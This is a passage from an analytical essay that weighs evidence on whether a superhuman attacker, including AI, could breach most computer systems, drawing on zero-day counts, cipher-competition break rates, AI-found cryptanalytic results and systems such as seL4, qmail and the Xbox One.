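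The low overlap could mean that software contains very many vulnerabilities. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in the same software and only 6 appear on both lists. If each team were equally likely to find any flaw, the best estimate of the total would be 100 × 100 ÷ 6, or about 1,700, most of which neither team has found. That many undiscovered flaws would help a superhuman attacker. But the overlap would also be low if the teams looked in different places, as Ablon and Bogart suspect private exploit developers and public bug hunters do. These groups often use different methods and want different flaws. The flaws found by two rival spy agencies might overlap more.

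More than half of BUSBY's 207 vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public in March 2016. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review, counted 90 zero-days that attackers were caught using worldwide in 2025. The count was 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. One group's stock was therefore larger than a typical year's worldwide count. However, the group built up that stock over many years and may not have used all of it. One exploit developer told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits went unused.

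*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reported that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attributed the increase mainly to attackers exploiting dangerous flaws faster, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

### Attacks that leave no trace

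These annual counts include only attacks that somebody noticed. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count, far less than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack and attackers have become better at hiding, either of which would lower the count. They also think their figure of 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as the routers between a company's network and the internet, is too low. Most of these devices lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers.

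Some attacks give the victim almost nothing to notice. A codebreaker who intercepts radio messages never touches the sender's machine. Side-channel attacks can be nearly as hard to detect. During a Spectre attack, the victim's program keeps giving correct answers, no files change, and nothing crashes. A defender might spot unusual activity in the processor's cache, but only by watching for it at the time. If the attacker records a computer's sound or power use from outside, the computer may hold no evidence of the attack.

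Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software of millions of websites that became public in 2014, let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, including secret keys, without leaving anything unusual in the server's ordinary logs. Ablon and Bogart knew of no case in which attackers had used it, but they write that many people suspected someone had while it was still secret. Flame left evidence because it had to install itself on its victims' computers, and it carried its forged certificate with it. Stevens reconstructed much of the attack from that one certificate.

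The lack of known cases can therefore be strong evidence that nobody has used an attack, or almost no evidence, depending on how likely defenders were to catch it. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent estimate that someone has used the attack. If defenders would have caught its use 90 per cent of the time, hearing of no cases should lower our estimate to 9 per cent. If they would have caught it 1 per cent of the time, our estimate should barely move, to 49.7 per cent.

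An attack method is also more likely to be noticed the more often it is used. If each use has an independent 1 per cent chance of being noticed, five uses will probably all go unnoticed, but there is a 99 per cent chance that someone will notice at least one of 500. Years without a sighting are therefore decent evidence against mass use of a side channel by criminals, but poor evidence against a few careful uses by spies.

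### Should unreported losses count?

Some security specialists would leave secret attacks out of risk calculations. In Financial Cryptography's *Dan Bernstein rises to the Shamir-Grigg-Gutmann challenge* (2013), Ian Grigg argues that a business should estimate each risk as its likelihood times its consequences, using known cases to estimate the likelihood. Grigg and Peter Gutmann had claimed in 2011 that, over the previous decade and a half, nobody on the internet or in commerce had lost money because an attacker broke a "properly designed cryptosystem". Grigg accepts that somebody has probably lost money this way without reporting it. But he argues that for risk analysis, "Unreported losses don't exist", because people who count losses they can't show are guessing.

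Grigg has a point, because if we can add as many secret attacks as we like, no evidence could ever show that a system is safe, which is the problem Herley described. But Grigg is writing about attackers who want money, and explicitly sets espionage aside. The countries that bought Crypto AG's machines lost secrets, and most had no way of knowing it. The German navy investigated its losses more than once during the war and wrongly concluded that Enigma was secure, and an analyst who counted only proven losses would have made the same mistake.

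In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues for taking secret attacks seriously. He suggests that an attacker with a huge budget would hire mathematicians to break ciphers and keep quiet about it. The NSA is reputedly the world's largest employer of mathematicians, and its former staff have a lifelong duty of secrecy. Bernstein concludes that the NSA "surely" knows how to break some proposed ciphers that nobody has publicly broken. This is plausible, but while he shows that the NSA has a motive and the means, we can't estimate from his argument how many ciphers it has secretly broken.

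It is better to include secret attacks and state how many we assume. For example, if defenders catch one zero-day attack in three, Google's 90 cases imply about 270 in total. Others can then use evidence such as BUSBY's records to dispute the one-in-three rate, but they have no way to check a claim that spies have secret methods of unknown power.

### How much secrecy helps the argument

Secret successes make up for some of the unpublished failures, but probably not all. In the earlier hypothetical example, skilled attackers broke 100 of 1,000 systems, but the public record suggested a success rate of 91 per cent. If spies had secretly broken another 100, the true rate would be 20 per cent. For the true rate to reach 91 per cent, spies would have had to break 810 of the 900 systems that had held out. Different numbers would give a different answer, but a record this biased is accurate only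 if many successes are secret.

Agencies also hide their failures, and have less reason to reveal them later. A retired codebreaker can write a popular book about reading Enigma, but would find it harder to sell one about a cipher nobody could read. So the four cases are themselves a sample of secret work biased toward successes. They also differ in how the attackers succeeded.

| Case | Time kept secret | What the attackers relied on |
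|---|---|---|
| Enigma | 1932–1974, about 41 years | New mathematics and machines, helped by bad procedure and stolen documents |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974–1990, about 16 years | A new attack class |
| Crypto AG | 1970–2020, 50 years | A planted weakness |
| Flame | 2010–2012, just over two years | A new variant of a published attack class |

Differential cryptanalysis is the clearest example of what the proponents have in mind. It was a powerful new attack class, and for 16 years people outside a small group designed ciphers without knowing about it. Enigma is a partial example. These cases strengthen the claim that new attack classes keep surprising defenders, and they suggest that some classes today are known only to an intelligence agency. Crypto AG and Flame add much less support. Buying Crypto AG required money and discretion, not an ability to find flaws that everyone else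 had missed.

The agencies' own choices also suggest that their secret abilities had limits. A declassified NSA history that Bernstein quotes recounts how the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the time needed to try every key, so cutting the key from 64 bits to 56 made such a search 256 times faster. An agency that already had a good shortcut would have had less need for a shorter key. Bernstein also cites a 2012 budget of $275 million for an NSA programme that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. These choices are only modest evidence, because planting a weakness may be easier than finding one.

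Flame gives a similar hint. Fillinger and Stevens report a reviewer's observation that its creators could have skipped the clever mathematics if they could do about 2⁶⁵ MD5 computations in a reasonable time. That is roughly 48,000 times the estimated computation needed for the attack they used, so they probably didn't have that much computing power to spare.

Secret zero-days are poor evidence that many unknown classes of attack remain, but they help the proponents by suggesting that an attacker may not need a new class. The flaws that Ablon and Bogart discuss, such as buffer overflows and command injection (getting a program to run the attacker's text as a command), mostly belong to classes that were already public. About 35 per cent of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count involved memory corruption, which includes buffer overflows. Ablon and Bogart write that "any serious attacker can always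 get an affordable zero-day for almost any target".

That is some of the best support so far for the claim that a superhuman attacker could breach most systems, although a single zero-day often gets an attacker through only one layer of defence. It doesn't establish the strongest claim, that such an attacker could breach any system named in advance. For that we would need to know which targets the agencies tried and failed to break, which they rarely disclose. DES is a partial exception. IBM's team knew of a secret class of attack that worked against many other ciphers, and designed DES so that the attack could not practically break it.

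## What share of cipher designs break when all are counted?

Spy agencies seldom reveal which ciphers they couldn't break, but public competitions for new ciphers list every entrant, so anyone can calculate years later what share of the designs have been broken. Most of the history of computer attacks lacks the total needed to calculate such a share.

NIST runs the best-known competitions. Teams submit full specifications, NIST publishes them, and cryptographers around the world, including the rival teams, try to break them. NIST then drops some designs, and the rest go on to another round. One contest, which began in late 2017 with 69 entrants, was for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and digital signature schemes that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key methods that websites use today.

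### The 69 post-quantum designs

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 designs up to 1 November 2023. He counted a design as broken if researchers knew how to break its smallest version with less work than searching for an AES-128 key, which was the minimum security level NIST had set for entrants. AES-128 is the version of the standard cipher with 128-bit keys, and NIST estimated that finding a key takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. When the published work left it unclear whether an attack required less work than that, Bernstein counted the design as unbroken. He ignored bugs in the designers' software.

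By this standard, cryptographers broke 21 designs during the first round and another 12 later. They broke some almost immediately. Bernstein and Tanja Lange broke HK17 before the end of 2017 with an attack that took about 2¹⁶ simple computations, and one attack on CFPKM ran faster than the designers' own software.

Other breaks are only theoretical. An attack on LOCKER would take about 2⁹³ operations, or about 300 years on a machine doing a billion billion operations a second. EMBLEM counts as broken by a margin of only 7 bits, and Bernstein accepts that a more precise estimate might change that result. A count of breaks is therefore more useful if it separates the attacks that somebody demonstrated from those whose required computation was only estimated.

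| Group of designs | Number | Known to be broken by November 2023 | Broken by a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entrants | 69 | 33 (48%) | 20 (29%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) | 4 (14%) |
| Unbroken, but not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

These rates apply to the designs as first submitted. Picnic's designers, for example, had already repaired the scheme before NIST chose it for round 2, so Bernstein counts the original as broken and the repaired version as a new design outside the 69.

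He compares the results with some optimistic guesses. One is that at least 90 per cent of entrants are secure, because designers catch most of their own mistakes. Another is that at least 90 per cent of those that survive a round of public review are secure, because most attacks should have turned up by then. If each design had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of 12 or more failures among the 48 survivors would be about 1 in 450. The chance of ten or more among NIST's 28 choices would be about 1 in 4,000, and the chance of 33 or more among all 69 designs would be about 1 in 700 trillion.

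Excluding the designs that were already broken necessarily lowered the rate, from 48 to 25 per cent. NIST then picked 28 of the 48 remaining designs, saying that security was its most important criterion, but the rate among its picks was, surprisingly, higher, at 36 per cent. NIST had kept ten of the 12 designs that later failed and only 18 of the other 36.

Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1 per cent of the time. That probably overstates the case, because his calculation also factors in how unlikely it was that no more than 12 of the 48 designs would fail. If we take the 12 failures as given, 28 designs chosen at random would include at least ten of the failed ones about 4 per cent of the time.

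The failures were not independent either, as Bernstein points out. Four of NIST's choices relied on the same type of error-correcting code, and a single improved attack broke them all. Two others, LEDAkem and LEDApkc, were similar enough for their teams to merge them. If we count the four as one design and the two as another, 6 of NIST's 24 choices failed, against 2 of the 20 designs it passed over. A random choice would do at least that badly about 19 per cent of the time. The gap also nearly disappears if we count only demonstrated attacks. So NIST may have done no worse than chance, but there is no sign that it could tell which of the unbroken designs would last.

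Bernstein suggests two explanations for the gap, if it is real. NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may be weaker. Or cryptographers may have spent more time attacking the designs NIST chose, in which case some of the 20 others have weaknesses nobody has found. If researchers broke six more of those 20, the failure rate for all 48 survivors would rise to 37.5 per cent, slightly above the rate for NIST's choices. Bernstein co-designed several of the entrants and is a persistent critic of NIST, so readers may want to treat the first explanation with caution. But he lists every break, so others can check the count.

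The second explanation matters more for superhuman attackers. If designs survive partly because experts are too busy to attack them, an AI that could study all of them closely would break more of them than experts have so far.

### SIKE

All these rates are minimums, because a design that nobody has broken may still be breakable. Judging a selection process too early is also misleading, because any process that skips the designs already broken has a perfect record on the day it chooses, even if it picks among the rest at random. The known failure rate of NIST's 28 choices rose from zero in January 2019 to 36 per cent less than five years later.

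SIKE, which came from a method that cryptographers published in 2011, is the best illustration. Its keys were unusually small, Google and Cloudflare tried it in a large experiment, and its supporters advertised that it had survived a decade of attacks. In July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for a fourth round. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break the version meant to be as secure as AES-128. Two other researchers had independently found a fast attack. Improved attacks later broke the largest version in 11 seconds.

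In SIKE, two people agree on a secret by each taking a secret walk through a huge collection of elliptic curves, moving from one curve to the next by maps called isogenies. Working out someone's walk from its first and last curves still seems to be hard. But to arrive at the same secret, both people must also publish where their walks send certain points on the first curve. The attack used these published points to reconstruct the walk. It does not seem to work on older isogeny methods, which publish no such points.

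Anyone assessing SIKE in June 2022 would have recorded 11 years without a serious break. Rainbow, a signature scheme that had been one of seven finalists, failed earlier that year, when Ward Beullens found a way to recover its secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

### Other competitions

Within 12 months, cryptographers broke five of the 15 ciphers entered in the AES competition, which suggests that roughly a third of new designs fail in their first year. With only 15 ciphers, though, the true rate could be anywhere between 12 and 62 per cent.

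Competition winners have done better than entrants as a whole. The AES winner has remained unbroken for more than two decades, although NIST was wrong to say that it was not vulnerable to timing attacks. Many AES programs look up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, and the time this takes can reveal the key. Keccak, which won the SHA-3 hash function competition in 2012, also remains unbroken. CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that also detect tampering, chose six winners in 2019, and no public attack broke any of them over the next three and a half years.

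One exception is DES, which won the first of these competitions in the 1970s with a key that was too short. Another is F-FCSR, one of eight stream ciphers, which encrypt data as a continuous flow, that the European project eSTREAM recommended in 2008. Researchers broke F-FCSR using 13 megabytes of its output, and eSTREAM withdrew its recommendation within five months.

NIST has chosen five of the 69 post-quantum designs as standards (Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon, SPHINCS+ and HQC), and nobody has publicly broken any of them. That is reassuring, but five is a small sample. Even if each had a 45 per cent chance of failing, all five would survive about 5 per cent of the time.

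The rates for entrants describe new designs that have had a few years of expert attention. They would be a poor guide to an old standard, since most of the weak designs of its generation have already dropped out. They are also of little use for judging a whole computer system, where an attacker can ignore the cipher and look for a mistake in the software around it, or trick an employee. And they measure the share of designs that eventually break, which can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeed. If 50 teams fail to break a design and the 51st succeeds, the design counts as broken even though only one attempt in 51 worked.

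### Breaks found with AI

NIST opened a second contest, for signature schemes only, in 2022. It kept 14 designs for the second round (Moody, 2024, *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates*) and nine for the third (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 14 May 2026). One of the nine was HAWK, the scheme that Anthropic's researchers attacked using Claude Mythos Preview.

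As with SIKE, the break came soon after NIST expressed confidence in the design. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day. At least one of the nine designs therefore failed within 11 weeks of being chosen.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a grid in a way that hides its simple structure, which the private key reveals. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid. Claude found one, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can use it to get the private key by finding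 the shortest step between points in a grid of n/2 + 1 dimensions, about half as many as before.

The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a challenge, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the project took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person guiding Claude was not an expert on lattices. The larger versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack. But the smaller of them, HAWK-512, was meant to match AES-128, and roughly halving the exponent puts it well below that level. HAWK would therefore count as broken under Bernstein's definition.

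Claude's results against symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, were more limited. Claude improved the best attacks on weakened versions with 7 of AES-128's 10 rounds, 13 of LEA's 24 and 6 of Serpent's 32. The best earlier attack on 13-round LEA needed about 2⁸⁶ operations, while Claude's takes under an hour on a desktop computer. None of its attacks broke a full cipher. Anthropic does not say how many ciphers Claude attacked without improving on earlier work, so we can't calculate a success rate.

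The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the difference on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026). The designer of a symmetric cipher can make it as messy as necessary, and extra intelligence may not help much to untangle it. A public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure with a shortcut for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and Green thinks too few experts have studied even the old ones for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. His explanation is plausible and fits the results so far, but those results come from only a few targets.

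In August, a wider study, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026), had AI agents propose large numbers of attacks on published designs and tested each one with exact calculations. Almost all the proposed attacks failed, but the few that worked showed that eight designs did not do what their designers had promised. In one electronic voting scheme, for example, a voter under threat could not hide how they had voted. Three other designs yielded no attack. The researchers chose which designs to target, so these counts do not give a failure rate for published designs.

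China's NGCC competition for new cryptographic standards may eventually provide such a count. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counted 104 public findings in the first three days of review in September. An AI-assisted search found bugs in the entrants' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs themselves on the second. Bernstein's method would count the five broken designs but not the code bugs.

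*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) counts failures as well as successes. It tests AI models on 191 tasks, drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. The five models in its first test solved a large majority of the easier tier, but those tasks use designs with known practical breaks, so the models may have learned of some of the attacks in training. The models were far from solving all of the harder tasks, which include designs people use today.

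Late in 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in more established cryptography. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November, with results from an internal version of Claude. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards that NIST based on Kyber and Dilithium. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice methods.

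A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

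This is better evidence for the proponents than failed competition entrants, however many there are, because it concerns methods that people already rely on. It weakens the assumption that a design is safe once experts have stopped finding problems with it. How much weaker that assumption becomes depends on how much work an attacker saves, which the companies have not disclosed.

### New attack classes or familiar techniques?

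Most of the breaks in these competitions look like familiar methods applied to new designs, whereas the argument about superhuman attackers implies that many attack classes remain undiscovered. BIG QUAKE and Round2 both failed because they reused a hash function for different purposes without keeping the uses separate, an avoidable mistake. The attack on the four related designs improved algebraic methods that cryptographers already used. None of the breaks Bernstein lists came from a quantum attack, even though the competition existed because of quantum computers.

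The AI results follow the same pattern. Cryptography Engineering describes the HAWK attack as a more thorough use of well-known tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics. In the eight designs that Olejnik and Naskrecki broke, the underlying hard mathematical problem remained unbroken, and the flaw was in what the designers had built on it.

The attack on SIKE comes closest to a new class of attack. Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani that designers of isogeny schemes had not considered a threat. Their attack worked against every scheme that published the same kind of extra points, but its reach was much narrower than that of differential cryptanalysis, which threatened many kinds of ciphers.

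So the competitions only weakly support the claim that many attack classes remain undiscovered. They more strongly support the idea that a tireless attacker could do a lot of damage with the classes we already know, at least against new public-key designs. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found might be an exception, but the companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't yet tell whether they used a new class of attack.

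## Which systems have held out against sustained attack?

Cipher competitions list every entrant, but nobody keeps a similar list for operating systems, phones or mail servers. People who doubt that a clever enough attacker always gets in therefore tend to name particular systems that nobody has broken. Anyone can make such a list in hindsight by leaving out the systems that fell. Some systems are also called unbroken because skilled people attacked them and failed, but others because hardly anyone tried, or because their makers promised so little that the successful attacks don't count.

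The table covers eight systems that have a reputation for being unbroken or very hard to break.

| System | The claim | Exposure | Attackers | What failed around it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time pad, a cipher | A message reveals only its length, if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused | Over a century | Intelligence agencies | Users who reused keys | Unbreakable within its claim |
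| AES, a cipher | Nobody can feasibly find the key | Since 1998 | Cryptographers worldwide | Programs that leaked the key through timing | No practical public attack |
| seL4, the core of an operating system | Programs can't alter or read each other's data without permission, under listed assumptions | Since 2009 | A professional team for six weeks, plus outside researchers | Secrecy, through timing leaks such as Spectre | Broken only outside its claim |
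| HACMS aircraft | Remote attackers can't disrupt the flight | Trials up to 2017 | Professionals with the source code | Camera software | Unbroken in short trials |
| FETT processors | The hardware blocks common classes of software attack | Three months in 2020 | Over 580 researchers | Links between hardware, firmware and operating system | Broken ten times |
| qmail, a mail server | No security holes, with listed exclusions | Since 1997 | Anyone who wanted the reward | Default installations | Broken in 2020, though its author points to an exclusion |
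| Lockdown Mode on iPhones | Apple knows of no successful attack by commercial spyware | Since 2022 | Spyware companies, number of attempts unknown | iPhones without it | No known break |
| Xbox One, a games console | Only approved software runs | From November 2013 | Hobbyists and researchers | Nothing comparable | Broken in March 2026 |

### The one-time pad and AES

The one-time pad is the only system in the table whose security doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. The sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of a random key. If the key is as long as the message and nobody reuses it, every possible message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well. An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted five-letter word can't tell whether it is "tanks" or "ships".

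But someone must still produce the keys, deliver them and destroy them after use. During the Second World War, Soviet suppliers printed some pages of key twice. Subtracting one message from another encrypted with the same page cancels the key, just as the key cancels in differential cryptanalysis. American and British codebreakers eventually read at least parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages this way. They identified Soviet spies from these messages without ever breaking the one-time pad itself.

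AES has no such proof behind it. People trust it because many experts have tried to break it since its designers submitted it in 1998, and it is probably the best example of a system that has survived decades of such attacks. In 2011 cryptographers found an attack on the full cipher that is about four times faster than trying every key, but that is still far too slow to use. The unnamed algorithms in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses are unlikely to include AES, because the post-quantum methods that both companies are now hurrying to adopt replace existing public-key algorithms, and AES is not one of those.

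### What the seL4 developers proved

An attacker who can't break a cipher will usually attack the software around it. seL4 is the best-known candidate for software that has held out against sustained attack. It is a microkernel, a stripped-down version of the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. Its developers kept it to about 10,000 lines of code by moving everything else into ordinary programs. If the kernel works correctly, an attacker who takes over one program can't get into another unless the system's configuration permits it.

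The developers proved this in stages. They first wrote a specification of everything the kernel may do, and treated the specification and the code as machines that move from one state to another. In 2009 they proved that, from any starting state and after any sequence of events, the code can reach only states that the specification allows. A buffer overflow that corrupted the kernel's memory would produce a state the specification doesn't allow, so the proof rules it out. They then proved integrity, meaning that a program can't change data it has no permission to change.

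Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), added a proof of confidentiality. They assumed that all programs on the machine are malicious and cooperate, and that the attacker knows all of the kernel's code. They proved a form of noninterference. Roughly, if the same system runs twice and the only difference is a secret in one partition (a walled-off group of programs), then any other partition without permission to receive information from the first must observe the same thing both times. The team found no leaks that required changes to the kernel's code, but had to forbid several operations between partitions, including deleting a permission, which could be visible to the other partition.

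*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, plus nine to improve the tools. The correctness proof ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of the kernel.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's assumptions. The hardware must work as the model predicts. About 340 lines of low-level ARM code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could leak, which the developers say they know is false.

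### Did Spectre break seL4?

Böhme (2024) argues in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that we should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws, partly because designers don't know every property a secure system needs. One of his examples is the seL4 kernel. He says people learned that its running time also had to be independent of secrets only after Spectre violated its confidentiality guarantee.

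A program on a computer running seL4 could use Spectre to read secrets it had no permission to see, but this did not contradict seL4's security proof. Murray and colleagues had explicitly excluded timing channels, which Spectre relies on, from the proof in 2013, more than four years before researchers disclosed Spectre. They warned that users would need other defences against these channels, and argued that nobody could fully eliminate them on modern hardware.

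It is also a weaker example of an unknown danger than Böhme suggests, because the developers knew about this class of attack and missed only this one instance. Those who make the argument about superhuman attackers can fairly reply that knowing about the class didn't protect anyone. Attackers can also use a published list of assumptions to decide where to look.

The damage was limited, though, because the assumption about leaks applies only to the confidentiality proof. An attacker using Spectre could read another program's data but couldn't change it, unless the stolen data included something like a password. Rowhammer is a bigger threat to the integrity proof because it changes memory directly, which violates the assumption that the hardware works.

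Closing the gap has been slow. *Time Protection* (2018) called isolation in memory a solved problem and timing an unsolved one. It proposed that operating systems also isolate programs in time, which means stopping them from affecting each other's speed, for example by dividing the cache between them or clearing it when the processor switches programs. Sison was still reporting progress towards verifying time protection at a conference in September 2026 (*Where are we with Time Protection?*). The confidentiality proof now also covers seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors, but with the same exclusion.

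### The HACMS aircraft

A proof can't show whether its assumptions hold in a real machine, so it helps to have skilled people attack the machine. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme. It hired a red team of professional hackers to attack vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the software.

The red team had the design documents, all the source code and six weeks for each assessment. It had to attack remotely, and the rules excluded physical access, hardware attacks and radio jamming.

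In the first assessment, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The programme also included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

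The researchers then spent 16 months rebuilding the quadcopter's software, including about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new language that prevents memory corruption, and proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message without the right credentials. The red team attacked it for another six weeks and failed to get in.

In the next phase, the researchers made the test harder. They put an ordinary Linux system, which ran the camera, on the same computer as the critical software and used seL4 to keep the two apart. They gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux system. After six weeks, the red team had not broken out of the Linux system or disrupted either aircraft. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

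In February 2017 the Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious software attacked its mission computer from the camera and from an infected USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

The red team had broken the original vehicles, so incompetence doesn't explain its later failures, but the originals were easy targets. Fisher and colleagues think the quadcopter's manufacturer cared more about making sure someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out.

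The rules also excluded Rowhammer and Spectre, the two attacks that proponents cite most often. An attacker with administrator control of the Linux side has the access needed to try either, but the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. The trials are therefore good evidence that the rebuilt software could resist six weeks of expert attack, but they didn't test for flaws in the chips. The people who reported the results also ran the programme or developed the technology, though they published the quadcopter's code.

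### The FETT processors

DARPA later tested hardware against many more attackers. Its SSITH programme had paid several teams to design processors that block common attacks even when the software running on them is vulnerable. From July to October 2020, the agency ran a bug bounty called FETT, in which it loaded the new processors with deliberately vulnerable programs and offered rewards to anyone who could exploit them. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours trying, according to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021). They found ten vulnerabilities, or about one for every 1,300 hours of work, and seven of the ten were critical.

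IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reported that DARPA called this a win. DARPA said the researchers had tested more than 980 processors, but these were copies of a few designs running in Amazon's cloud, so the ten vulnerabilities don't imply that 1 per cent of designs fail.

Attackers found most of the vulnerabilities through an open challenge to write any program that would contradict the designers' security claims, rather than through the programs DARPA had supplied. Most of the critical vulnerabilities arose where the hardware, its built-in software and the operating system interacted. That supports the proponents' argument that attackers do well by crossing between layers. We would have learned more from the trial if DARPA had given the same people the same time to attack ordinary processors.

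### qmail, Lockdown Mode and the Xbox One

Products in daily use face more attackers than a trial can hire, but nobody records how many try. The classic example is qmail, a mail server that Daniel Bernstein wrote in the 1990s. In March 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in it. *The qmail security guarantee* excludes attacks that only overload the server and flaws in the operating system or other programs. Attackers had a stronger incentive than the $500, because by 2007 more than a million mail servers ran qmail or a close relative, according to The Morning Paper's *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2018).

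Bernstein still states on his page that nobody has found a security hole in qmail, but many specialists would disagree. In 2005 a researcher reported that qmail miscounted the size of extremely large blocks of data. Bernstein replied that nobody gives a mail process that much memory. In 2020 the security company Qualys showed that an attacker could use one of these errors to run code remotely on a default installation. Bernstein answered that he had long stated in the guarantee his assumption that memory would be limited, and that he recommended setting a limit. His guarantee may have survived, but administrators who installed qmail without the limit were vulnerable for years.

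qmail's record may also look better than it is because of what people compare it with. Bortzmeyer (2010) complains that Bernstein compares it only with sendmail, an older program with a bad reputation, and never mentions rivals such as Postfix, Exim and Courier. If some of those did as well without a guarantee, qmail would be a less remarkable survivor.

The evidence for Lockdown Mode is harder to judge. Apple introduced this optional setting in 2022 for people who might be targeted with mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments. It switches off some of an iPhone's features to make the phone harder to attack. Apple's spokesperson said only that the company was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device using it, which is a weaker claim than the headline of MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026). The head of Amnesty International's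 security lab, which investigates such attacks, had also seen no evidence of one.

Amnesty's statement matters more than Apple's because the lab has less reason to protect the product. Spyware companies also have a strong motive to break into protected phones, since the people who turn the setting on are often the ones their customers want to watch. But the best spyware tries to leave no trace, and nobody outside these companies knows how many attempts they have made. The companies may have given up on protected phones because other targets were easier. heise online's *Apple* reported that when Apple made its statement in March 2026, it was also warning owners of older iPhones about attacks on out-of-date software.

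The Xbox One shows that a system can resist attack for years and still be broken eventually. Microsoft launched the console in November 2013, and for years it ran only software the company had approved. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that numerous attempts to get past its protections failed. In March 2026, after more than 12 years, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot called the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defences.

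Gaasedelen used voltage glitching, which means cutting a chip's power for an instant so that it skips or garbles an instruction. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) explains that the attack needs two precisely timed glitches while the console starts up. The first makes the processor skip the steps that set up its memory protection. The second interrupts it as it copies data and makes it jump to the attacker's instructions. Gaasedelen couldn't see what was happening inside the chip and had to build new tools to find the right moments. Microsoft can't patch the flaw because the start-up code is a permanent part of the chip, but the attack works only on the original 2013 model.

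In early 2026 the Xbox One still counted as a system that had survived for 12 years, just as SIKE had once survived for 11. The attack that broke the Xbox One belonged to a well-known class, so the delay came from the difficulty of carrying it out. A tireless attacker with good tools might have needed much less time, though it would still have needed physical access to a console. Attackers may also have lacked motivation. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* pointed out that owners could run their own programs by registering as developers, which removed a common reason for breaking into a console.

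### How many similar guarantees failed?

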